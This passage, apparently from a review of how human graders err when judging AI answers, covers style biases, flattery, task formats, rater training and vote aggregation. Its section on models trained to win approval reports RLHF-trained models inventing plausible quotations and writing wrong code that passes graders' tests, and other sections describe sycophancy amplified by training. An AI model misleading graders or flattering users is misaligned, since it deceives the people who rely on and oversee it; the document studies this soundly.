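The reverse experiment keeps the style and changes the facts. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims in long AI-written research reports. Each specialist had proposed the questions behind the reports, in a field where they had published, and chose the three reports they felt surest about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. For most of these, the researchers had altered a genuine sentence to add a realistic error, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualification. The specialists knew that their full pay depended on hidden tests, but they judged only 60.8% of them correctly.

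Four out of five test claims contained a planted error, so a person who rejected every claim would have scored about 80%. If each verdict is counted as right or wrong, the specialists missed between 24% and 49% of the planted errors. In four further rounds, they compared the existing verdict with evidence from an AI checker that disagreed with it, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. This gain reflects both the specialists' skill and the AI's help.

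Experts can therefore miss many errors in fluent text within their own fields. But Huang and colleagues did not show anyone the same errors in a cautious tone, so we can't tell from their result how much an authoritative style contributes to missed errors, or whether experts resist it better than crowdworkers do.

### Length, lists and order

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. The model also rewrote the plain versions, so that both answers in a pair had gone through the same process. For each feature, three people compared the two answers in each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

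These changes mostly did not make people prefer a response. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. The exception was lists, which people liked about as much as the reward models did. The paper reports that the models chose the more list-like version 89.5% of the time.

Some of the rewrites changed the content as well as the style. For example, one plain answer states that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. Its longer version adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and the name of a stress hormone, so a grader could prefer it for the extra information. The vague versions leave out facts, which is a good reason to reject them.

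A smaller test found a weaker preference for formatting. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers. Each pair had one answer in plain prose and one with markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold type and bullet points. They chose the markdown answer 57% of the time, which is compatible with no preference. Four of the five language models that judged such pairs chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

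Evidence on length is mostly observational. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares AI systems that hold spoken conversations, human judges favoured longer responses by 12.9 percentage points and language-model judges by 17.3. The longer responses may simply have contained more useful material. Hosking and colleagues found that scores rose with length only until repetition became a problem.

Answer order seems to have little effect on human graders. The human judges in *MTalk-Bench* had a position bias of only −1.76 points, and de Langis and colleagues found no preference for the first or second answer in PreferRead. Shuffling the order takes almost no effort, so researchers have no reason to rely on these null results.

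Much less is known about how one item influences the grading of another. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a normal answer with one written for a different request. Raters rightly marked the mismatched answer as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, which do not depend on the request. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a bad first impression lowers the grade on unrelated qualities. Raters who had just checked an answer for errors also gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than other raters' scores did. Neither result shows whether an excellent answer makes the next item look worse. Researchers could test this by showing the same answer to some raters after a good one and to others after a poor one.

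### Flattery

People seem to like flattery more when they are its target. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering responses about 9% higher in quality, both in hypothetical situations and in live conversations, and trusted the flattering model more. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, raters read answers to opinions that researchers had prepared, and they chose the flattering version only about half the time. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this explanation is tentative.

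Flattery raises grades only up to a point. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people rate AI responses, ranging from critical to extremely flattering, to personal and workplace conflicts. Ratings peaked at the middle of the five levels, where the AI supported the user but still gave a balanced analysis.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and two had instructions to flatter, either mildly or strongly. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version with no special instructions. It also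 scored significantly lower on respect than all three others. The flattering versions did no better than the one with no special instructions.

In a separate automated test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version still ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most flattering version 8.7%. But the participants never saw these factual questions, so their ratings do not show that they preferred false answers. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions to the models changed tone and agreement together, so people may have disliked being contradicted, or only the way the model contradicted them. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the models' help. Another language model scored the final emails, and their quality did not differ significantly between model versions.

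### Models trained to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could still tell right answers from wrong ones after models were trained with RLHF. The misleading features arose from training and were not chosen by the researchers. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had the story and three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

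The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model for this task and once with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in answers approved | Graders' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
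|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Story questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points, according to the study's figures as cited in *The Policy Cliff* (2025). With the task-specific reward, graders did worse than chance.

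The graders did not put in less effort after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes for the stories both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The trained models had become better at producing what graders look for. On the story questions, they invented plausible quotations and statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model had been rewarded for passing each problem's two easiest tests. Some of its wrong programs passed all the tests that graders wrote, and its code was harder to read.

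Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, found serious problems in the training code. It cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and it did not give the reward model any of the story. As a result, the model could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could score arguments only on whether they sounded good. About 35% of the programming problems had also lost part of their text.

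When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and made other changes, including using a newer model, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human grading, the task-specific reward or the programming task.

The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, at least as an estimate of the size of the effect. It does not undermine the result about graders, who had the stories the model lacked and still approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. The experiment is therefore still good evidence that answers selected to sound right can fool people who have a few minutes per item.

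### Taste or error

People have good reasons to prefer a clear or confident answer. A list of steps is easier to follow while cooking. An answer full of doubts may be useless, as some were in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that but could explain ordinary gin. It would be reasonable to give this answer a low overall score.

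Confidence can also be legitimate evidence of accuracy. If a model hedges mostly when it is wrong, as in the first hedging condition, people should trust its hedged statements less. But relying on confidence misleads them when a model hedges correct statements or sounds sure of everything.

Whether an experiment can separate taste from error depends largely on what it asks people to judge.

| What changes | What people judge | How to interpret a change in grades |
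|---|---|---|
| An answer becomes more list-like | Which version they prefer | Could be taste or error |
| An assistant becomes less agreeable | Respect, satisfaction and trust | Could be a reaction to tone or to disagreement |
| A model writes more confidently | Whether the facts are wrong | Error, if a separate check supplies the true error rate |
| Researchers hedge correct statements | Whether the statements are correct | Error caused by the hedge |
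| Training changes a model's answers | Whether the answers are correct | Error, but from an unknown mix of style and false evidence |

A stronger design would combine these approaches. Researchers would write a true and a false version of each answer, each in a confident and a cautious tone, and show every rater one of the four. Raters would judge separately whether the facts are right and how much they like the answer. If they approve more false answers in the confident tone, they are making errors. They are only expressing a preference if they like the confident versions better but spot false statements equally well in both tones.

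### Why training amplifies bias

Random errors weaken the signal in a set of grades, while a shared bias gives training something wrong to learn. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when a user states a false belief and the model can either agree or correct it. In the standard mathematical description of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

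new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose that before training a model agrees with users as often as it corrects them, and that raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. A common type of reward model turns this preference into a reward gap of 0.20, the logarithm of 55/45. The trained model then agrees 55% of the time with β = 1, 73% with β = 5, 88% with β = 10 and 98% with β = 20.

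Random error, by contrast, shrinks the reward gap without reversing it. Suppose careful raters choose the correction 70% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.85 in its favour. If half of all verdicts are replaced by coin tosses, raters choose the correction only 60% of the time and the gap falls to 0.41. Training still moves the model towards correcting the user, but needs about twice the β to move it as far.

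Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on public reward models, using 64 answers to each question that agreed with a false belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. When the researchers drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward, drawing more answers made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the others. The same process can therefore strengthen honesty where correcting answers earn more reward. If a model almost never agrees with false beliefs, training has little agreement to amplify.

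They also suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question grades the answer, since that person may share the false belief. They have not tested this, but it matters for developers who train on users' ratings of answers to their own questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely flattering. When a user claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, it called this "incredibly powerful". Chandna and colleagues accept that deployed systems have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to training on feedback from users rather than hired raters.

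Random error can also do harm. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data, so that chance errors average out. With a limited number of grades, a reward model will overrate some answers by accident, and strong training can push an AI toward those answers too. Collecting more grades makes these accidents rarer.

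## Which task formats make grading more consistent

Developers can try to prevent grading errors by changing what they ask raters to do. In repeated evaluations, comparisons and short scales seemed to produce more consistent results, but those studies also differed in their raters and questions, so experiments that test several formats on the same items are better evidence.

Most of these experiments measure agreement, which can rise because a format captures fewer distinctions. *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation* (2024) compared two ways for crowdworkers to show how two pieces of text are related, for example as cause and result. Workers who could answer freely agreed more than workers who had to pick from fixed options. But the free answers clustered on a few common relations, and half the relation types in the scheme never appeared in the combined labels, while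 all of them appeared with the fixed options.

### Rating one answer or comparing two

In direct rating, people have to decide what a score of 4 means and apply that standard to every answer. Comparing two answers doesn't require this standard, so it doesn't matter how harshly a rater grades. The psychologist Louis Thurstone developed the theory of such comparisons in 1927. Many developers assume that preferences are more reliable than scores.

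Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared scoring answers with choosing between them, using 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data. Their 33 raters were students on a graduate computer science course. The students had an hour of training, but their instructions were deliberately vague about what "quality" meant. Each student scored 80 answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same answers in pairs. Two students judged each pair. The researchers converted the scores into preferences by checking which answer in each pair had scored higher.

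| Verdicts of two students on the same pair | From scores | From direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 54% | 59% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 19% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Students called fewer ties when making comparisons, which produced more matching verdicts but also more contradictions. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that preference data is of higher quality.

When the same student scored both outputs in a pair and also chose between them directly, the two methods gave the same verdict on only 60% of pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things. But no student repeated a task in the same format, so ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the mismatch. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters who judged the same items twice in the same format repeated only 68% of their preferences.

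In an earlier study, most of the mismatch between scores and direct comparisons involved ties. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected human scores from 1 to 7 and separate comparisons for 500 pairs of answers. The two formats produced different verdicts on 59% of pairs. One format produced a tie and the other a winner on 45% of pairs, and the two produced opposite winners on 14%.

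The choice of format can still affect which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, then had each model pick the best of 64 answers to each new request. When people compared these picks with a reference model's answers, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the score-trained model's won 39.2%. When people scored the answers instead, this advantage disappeared.

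*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that raters agreed modestly more when they compared images than when they scored them. Five people judged the same 612 pairs, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.373 for direct preferences and 0.306 for preferences derived from scores. All five gave the same verdict on 42.4% of pairs but the same score to only 5.7% of images. This larger gap is misleading because the comparison had three possible verdicts, while the scale had five points.

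Agreement between raters can't show which format is more accurate, so Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested formats on answers whose intended quality they knew. They told a language model to write legal documents, such as client emails and transaction checklists, at an excellent, good or intermediate level. Fifty-one practising lawyers alternated between comparing the three versions in pairs and scoring each with a rubric that legal experts had written for the task. The lawyers' comparisons favoured the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for their rubric scores. Each comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and each rubric score took 4.7 minutes.

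Length may explain much of this result. The better versions were usually longer, so a lawyer who picked the longer document would have done well. For 300 comparisons, Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker version to reverse which one was longer. They estimate that length was linked to about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better version. If the same share applies to all the comparisons, the rest of the lawyers' preference is about 6 points above chance, compared with 4 for the rubrics. Length may have raised the rubric scores too, and a longer legal analysis may really be better.

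The rubrics may also have been poorly suited to detecting the differences in quality. In about three quarters of cases, two versions of different quality got the same points on a criterion.

Comparison saves less time when the task is simple. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people needed only about 10 seconds to rate how well a caption fitted an image, and they spent much of that time reading. They agreed more when comparing than when rating, but they were not significantly faster.

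### How many points a scale needs

A longer scale lets raters record finer differences, but they may not judge those differences consistently. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six language models grade the same 150 items on three scales. The items came from six collections and included chatbot answers, news summaries and possibly toxic statements.

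| Scale | Reliability of the 12 students' average | Implied reliability of one student | Agreement between student and model averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.65 | 0.853 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.57 | 0.805 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.63 | 0.840 |

The panel's reliability hardly changed across scales, because averaging 12 people removes most individual error. The third column, which applies the Spearman–Brown formula, shows a larger difference for a single rater. The middle scale did worst, so the results don't support a rule that shorter scales are better. For chatbot answers from one collection, people and models agreed most on the 0-to-10 scale.

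Students could also enter fractions on every scale, such as 3.5 out of 5. The experiment therefore tested the range of numbers, not how many choices raters should have.

Describing what the points on a scale mean may help more. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked errors in Japanese translations and scored each passage from 0 to 100. The standard version of the task described four points on the scale. The new version described five ranges and allowed only scores in steps of 5. A score of 45 to 60, for example, meant that the main ideas came across but the text needed substantial revision.

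With the new version, the average gap between two translators' scores for the same passage fell from 15.9 points to 13.4. The time per passage rose from 151 seconds to 167. The new version also had clearer instructions and a tutorial, so the descriptions may account for only part of the improvement.

### One verdict or separate criteria

When raters give a single overall verdict, each has to decide how much accuracy, relevance and tone should count. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* argues that people are bad at condensing a long answer and a complex rubric into one number. It proposes that experts list the facts a good answer must contain and that software look for those facts in the answer. Scoring each criterion separately also gives raters less to weigh, but it requires more judgments.

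In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared two grading formats with six physicians and 300 answers that doctors and two language models had written to real patients' questions. The physicians judged whether each answer was correct and relevant and whether it communicated risks. They first graded half of the answers they were given as whole texts, and the other half by judging up to six randomly chosen sentences one at a time. They later graded many of the answers again in the other format.

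The researchers used the sentence ratings to rate each whole answer. They counted an answer as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, as relevant if any sentence was relevant, and as addressing risks if any sentence contained a warning. The table shows agreement corrected for chance.

| Quality | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentence verdicts combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
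| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

A rater can judge whether a statement about a dose is correct from the statement alone, but its relevance depends on the question and the rest of the answer. Neither format worked well for risks, possibly because a risk can come from a missing warning, which raters can't find by checking any one sentence.

The gain for correctness may be smaller than it looks. Bologna and colleagues measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which, like PABAK, is high whenever nearly all verdicts are the same. The physicians rated nearly all the sentences correct, and they may have missed some of the same errors, as Cecil and Freedman's medical raters did.

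Judging an answer sentence by sentence took 460 seconds, compared with 239 for judging it as a whole. Ratings based on three sentences correlated strongly with those based on six and took about half the time. Rating only three sentences is useful for estimating a model's average quality, but not for finding dangerous answers, because if one of six sentences is wrong, a random three will miss it half the time.

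The format also changed how the doctors' answers compared with the models'. The doctors wrote the shortest answers, which scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when graded whole and 0.99 when graded sentence by sentence. GPT-4's answers rose only from 0.92 to 0.98. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers had mistaken length for quality. But sentence grades would not show whether a short answer had left out something important.

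Other studies also disagree about whether splitting a grading task into smaller parts makes raters more consistent. *LongEval* (2023) found higher agreement when people checked small parts of a long summary against its source instead of grading the whole summary. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people grading students' writing agreed less on separate criteria than on overall performance. Agreement was at least tentatively acceptable for 32 of 72 criteria in medicine, but only 5 of 31 in economics.

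Whether splitting reduces error depends partly on how the developer combines the verdicts. Suppose a rubric has eight yes-or-no criteria and a rater judges each correctly 95% of the time. If an answer must meet all eight to pass, a flawless answer passes only 66% of the time (0.95⁸), because a single error fails it. If the score is the number of criteria met, each error changes it by only one point, and a flawless answer has a 93% chance of scoring higher than one that meets only six.

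This calculation assumes the slips are independent. If a halo effect lowers every grade at once, eight grades contain little more information than one.

### Marking errors in the text

Marking errors requires raters to identify a specific fault, which another person can then check. But a highlighting tool may not make raters more consistent. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) tested a screen that let raters select a word and see it highlighted throughout an article and its summaries. Six trained raters had previously picked the best of five summaries on a plainer screen. On the new screen, their agreement fell from an average kappa of 0.59 to 0.46, and the task took longer.

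The new screen also asked raters to rank as many of the best summaries as they liked, so the tool and the task changed at the same time. The raters had used the old screen for six months, and kappa recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items. Highlighting is probably not the main cause of the drop, since the rater who used it most lost less agreement than four of the other five. All six raters called the feature useful, including one who never used it. Gooding and colleagues suggest employees may feel obliged to praise a new tool.

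*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared three formats using professional translators. Three of them judged each translation, and the same three judged it in every format. The table shows how much they agreed on which of two translations was better, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Languages | Mark errors in one translation at a time | Mark errors in two side by side | Choose the better of two |
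|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Raters agreed most when they marked errors in translations shown side by side. Choosing the better translation without marking errors raised agreement only slightly, but Song and colleagues estimate that this method costs about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time. It also ranked the systems in mostly the same order.

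When two translations contained the same error, raters who saw them side by side were much more likely to mark it the same way in both. The rate rose from 27% to 68% for Chinese and from 45% to 79% for German. Some of this increase could be copying, since a rater who wrongly marks a phrase in one translation can repeat the mistake in the other. But marking also became more consistent between translations that raters had not seen together. In a check of 50 Chinese passages, the researchers found many accuracy errors that raters had marked when they saw translations side by side but not when they saw them one at a time. The raters had marked the single translations a year earlier, so experience may have helped too.

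### Several outputs on one screen

Seeing several outputs together saves raters from reading the source again and can help them spot a fault in one output after finding it in another. Zouhar and colleagues tested this in a larger campaign with ten sets of Japanese translations, nine by machines and one by people. Raters saw one to four translations of each text on a screen, marked errors and scored every translation.

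| Translations per screen | Seconds per passage | Errors marked per passage | Gap between two raters' scores | Gap between one rater's two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend having raters grade three translations at a time, which took 31% less time than grading one at a time and increased agreement between raters. However, individual raters were no more consistent with themselves, and they marked about a fifth fewer errors, so they may have saved some of the time by checking less thoroughly.

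The higher agreement may also partly reflect a narrower spread of scores. The average scores of the best and worst systems were 22.4 points apart with one translation per screen and 18.7 points apart with three. That is a drop of about a sixth, and the gap between raters shrank by roughly the same proportion.

Scores from different layouts are not interchangeable. Across the ten sets, the average score was 72.9 when raters saw translations one at a time and 76.9 when they saw three together, and the human translations rose from fifth place in the first layout to third in the second. A translation also scored about half a point lower when a stronger one was on the screen. Grouping translations at random keeps this effect from favouring any system.

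*SAM Audio* (2025), which describes a model that separates sounds in a recording, also reports that raters agreed more when they scored two outputs side by side and chose the better one than when they only scored or only compared. Doing both took about two minutes per item, while a comparison alone took one minute.

### Ties, reasons and restating the question

A tie option spares raters from guessing when they see no difference, but they disagree on how small a difference counts as a tie. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) measured how well crowdworkers agreed on whether there was a tie, ignoring which side they preferred, and found a kappa of only 0.073. The paper reports higher-quality judgments from forced choices than from choices with a tie option, and the lowest quality from direct grades.

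Ties also affect the measured size of a difference. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated observers who reported no preference when a difference was small, and counted each tie as half a vote for each side. This narrowed the margins of error but understated real differences. Ties are more common when models are close. Lee found a median tie rate of 11.4% among pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, and 21.1% among pairs with win rates near 50%.

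Dropping ties raised agreement between people from about 63% to 81% in a study that *MindTailor* (2026) cites.

A rater who doesn't know enough medicine to compare two answers could choose "cannot judge" instead of calling them equally good. None of these experiments tested that option. It would probably raise agreement by removing the hardest items, so researchers who offer it should report how often raters use it.

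Asking raters to explain their labels didn't raise agreement in the one direct test among these studies. In *ER-Test* (2022), kappa was 0.74 for crowdworkers who only labelled texts and 0.70 for those who also gave an explanation. Explanations are still useful because they can show that a rater misread the question.

Raters could also restate the question before they grade, which might prevent misreadings instead of only measuring them. Nobody appears to have tested whether this reduces mistakes in grading AI answers, though it is easy to try.

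### Reworking a naive item

Suppose a user writes, "I take the bus to work and back 11 days a month. A ticket costs €3 and a monthly pass costs €50. Should I buy the pass?" Answer A has headings, multiplies 11 by €3 to get €33, confidently recommends single tickets and adds tips on paying by phone. Answer B says in two sentences that 22 tickets cost €66, so the pass saves €16. The naive way to grade these answers is to show one rater the question and both answers and ask, "Which answer is better?"

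Three raters may all vote for A for different reasons. One may overlook "and back" and so think that A is right. Another may choose A for its tips without checking the sum. A third may assume that one ticket covers the return journey, which would make A correct.

A better version of the item has six changes:

| Change to the item | Error it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State that a ticket covers one direction | Raters fill a gap in the question differently | HealthBench physicians disagreed less on complete questions, but these were different questions |
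| Before showing the answers, ask what the user wants to know | The rater overlooks "and back" | Untested |
| Ask the rater to mark and correct any wrong statement | The rater skims the sum or trusts the confident tone | Agreement was higher with marking than with choosing alone in the study by Song and colleagues |
| Ask whether each answer as a whole deals with the question | Useful context looks irrelevant on its own | Bologna and colleagues found higher agreement on relevance for whole answers |
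| Offer "no real difference" and "cannot judge" separately | A guess looks like a preference | Mixed for ties, untested for "cannot judge" |
| Ask separately which answer the rater would rather read | A liking for detail counts as a verdict on accuracy | No direct test |

Raters would probably agree more on the new item, partly because its questions are narrower. People who disagree about how long an answer should be can still agree that €33 is the wrong total. The final question records their difference in taste, which the developer should not average into the accuracy grade.

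The longer form could easily double the time per item, as sentence grading did for the physicians, so the same budget would cover half as many items. To test whether the longer form is worth the extra time, a developer could plant known errors in a set of answers, randomly assign raters to the naive or the reworked form, and compare how many errors each group catches per hour.

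## Choosing, training and checking raters, and combining their grades

Clearer questions remove some errors, but grades still depend on who gives them. A developer has to choose raters, train them, check for bad grades and combine several raters' grades into one.

### What experts change

Experts seem to make fewer random errors than crowdworkers. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on German-language TikTok, an expert agreed with the crowd's majority verdict on 88.3% of items. Kappa averaged 0.65 between the expert and a single crowdworker, but 0.47 between two crowdworkers. The expert agreed with unanimous crowdworkers 96.3% of the time, so a developer with little expert time could use most of it on items on which crowdworkers disagree.

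Crowdworkers can also miss things that experts agree on. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) looked at conversations in which experts considered the replies dismissive. In 48% of them, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because conversations were classed as dismissive based on the experts' median rating.

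Expertise helps less when the criterion is vague. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts graded 60 examples of emotional support from AI. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 for soothing the user, 0.69 for reframing the problem and 0.40 for endorsement. With so few items, the kappa for endorsement could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous, and least about replies on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Jafari and colleagues attribute this to differences in risk tolerance and in views on how firmly a chatbot should direct someone in crisis. One psychiatrist prioritized safety, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. A larger panel would show how common each view is among psychiatrists,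 but it would not make them agree.

The right rater depends on the question. A pharmacist is a good judge of whether a dose is correct, but not necessarily of whether patients will find the answer clear. Kraus and Kroll argue that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, the grades should represent those users' preferences.

### Training raters

Companies that score school and university exams employ large pools of trained raters, many of whom do the work for years. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) cites research that found few large differences in how severely raters in such pools grade. AI developers more often hire crowdworkers or temporary experts, so one unusual rater can have more influence.

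Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, built ReaLMistake, a collection of 900 AI answers marked for errors, and prepared their raters unusually thoroughly. The 14 raters, all faculty members or graduate students, received a nine-page guide with worked examples and rules for borderline cases. For instance, if a model had to check every part of a claim and skipped one, the answer contained an error even if its conclusion was right.

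Each rater then graded five difficult practice cases for each of three tasks. The researchers checked the results and gave detailed feedback, and anyone who made major mistakes got five more cases. This continued until everyone understood the guide, which took about two weeks. In the real grading, one person marked each answer and another verified it, at about six minutes per answer. Raters could also choose "not sure", and the researchers dropped those cases.

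To test the process, Kamoi and colleagues had experts grade a sample of the answers again. Their average F1 score was 95.7 out of 100, but they missed about 12% of the errors in GPT-4's answers, compared with about 1% in those of Llama 2, a weaker model. Each figure comes from only about 100 answers. The F1 score was high partly because the researchers had designed the tasks to have clear right answers. No untrained group graded the same answers, so the study can't show how much the two weeks improved the grades.

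Practice on the job may help too. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers check facts in AI answers over several rounds. Individual accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, although weaker raters may also have dropped out in between. Taking a majority vote in the first round raised accuracy by less, to 80.6%.

### Checking the grades

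| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension questions | Raters who have misunderstood the basic task | Skimming on harder items |
| Items with known answers | Frequent errors of the kind being tested | Other errors, and mistakes in the answer key |
| Hidden repeats | Random choices and shifting standards | Misreadings that a rater repeats every time |
| A second reading of someone's grade | Errors that the first rater overlooked | Errors that both raters overlook |
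| An expert ruling on disagreements | Mistakes that only some raters made | Mistakes that every rater made |

Comprehension questions are usually easy. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* used questions on which nearly everyone in a trial had agreed. Raters failed 11.6% of them, with no significant difference between those who saw an AI's suggested labels and those who didn't. But the suggestions strongly affected the labels that raters gave elsewhere, so passing these questions did not show that a rater was judging independently.

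Items with known answers can be harder. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a study of how people grade translations, suggests using a set with known errors to check raters' competence. A short test only roughly separates good raters from poor ones. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, about 24% of raters who are right 70% of the time will pass, and about 4% of those who are right 90% of the time will fail. A developer who removes raters after one bad score will lose some good ones.

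A second reading mainly finds errors that the first rater missed. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google had professional translators mark errors in machine translations, then review either their own marks or a colleague's, without knowing whose they were. The translators kept more than 80% of their own marks and 62% to 67% of a colleague's. Even when reviewing their own marks, they added 30% to 41% as many new ones.

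Raters also agreed more often on which of two translations was better. For Chinese to English, agreement rose from about 53% when each rater had read once to 57% when the marks had been reviewed, and for English to German it rose from 57% to about 65%. The marks being compared came from separate groups of raters, so the increase wasn't simply due to one rater copying another. But a second reading takes extra time, and Riley and colleagues did not test whether combining two independent readings would have been better.

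A reviewer may also trust the existing marks too much. To test this, the researchers inserted false error marks at random places in one document per language pair. Reviewers left 12.8% of these unchanged in Chinese to English and 24.8% in English to German. One reviewer kept 78.8% of the false marks.

Having an expert rule only on items where raters disagreed saves expert time, but it leaves shared errors in place. Such a review would have missed most of the errors in Cecil and Freedman's medical answers. The researchers caught them by also using a language model to flag sections that the raters had passed unanimously.

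### Estimating who is right more often

A majority vote gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each rater's error rates without an answer key. The method works because accurate raters tend to agree with each other more than inaccurate ones do.

Suppose that raters A, B and C each mark 100 answers as correct or incorrect. To keep the sums short, assume that half the answers are correct and that each rater is equally good at recognising both kinds. The method then works as follows:

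1. It takes the majority verdict as a first guess. A matches the majority on 89 answers, and B and C on 79 each, so their estimated accuracies are 89%, 79% and 79%.
2. It uses these accuracies to estimate how likely each majority verdict is to be right. When A disagrees with B and C, the evidence for A is 0.89 / 0.11, or 8.1. The evidence for B and C is (0.79 / 0.21)², or 14.2. B and C are therefore right with a probability of 14.2 / (14.2 + 8.1), or 64%.
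3. It estimates the accuracies again. A now gets 36% of the credit for each answer on which the other two disagreed, instead of none. The new estimates are 88% for A and 75% for B and C.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the figures stop changing. They settle at 95% for A and 70% for B and C.

| Verdicts | Number of answers | Chance that the majority is right, first estimate | Final estimate |
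|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 47 | 99% | 99% |
| Only B disagrees | 21 | 89% | 95% |
| Only C disagrees | 21 | 89% | 95% |
| Only A disagrees | 11 | 64% | 22% |

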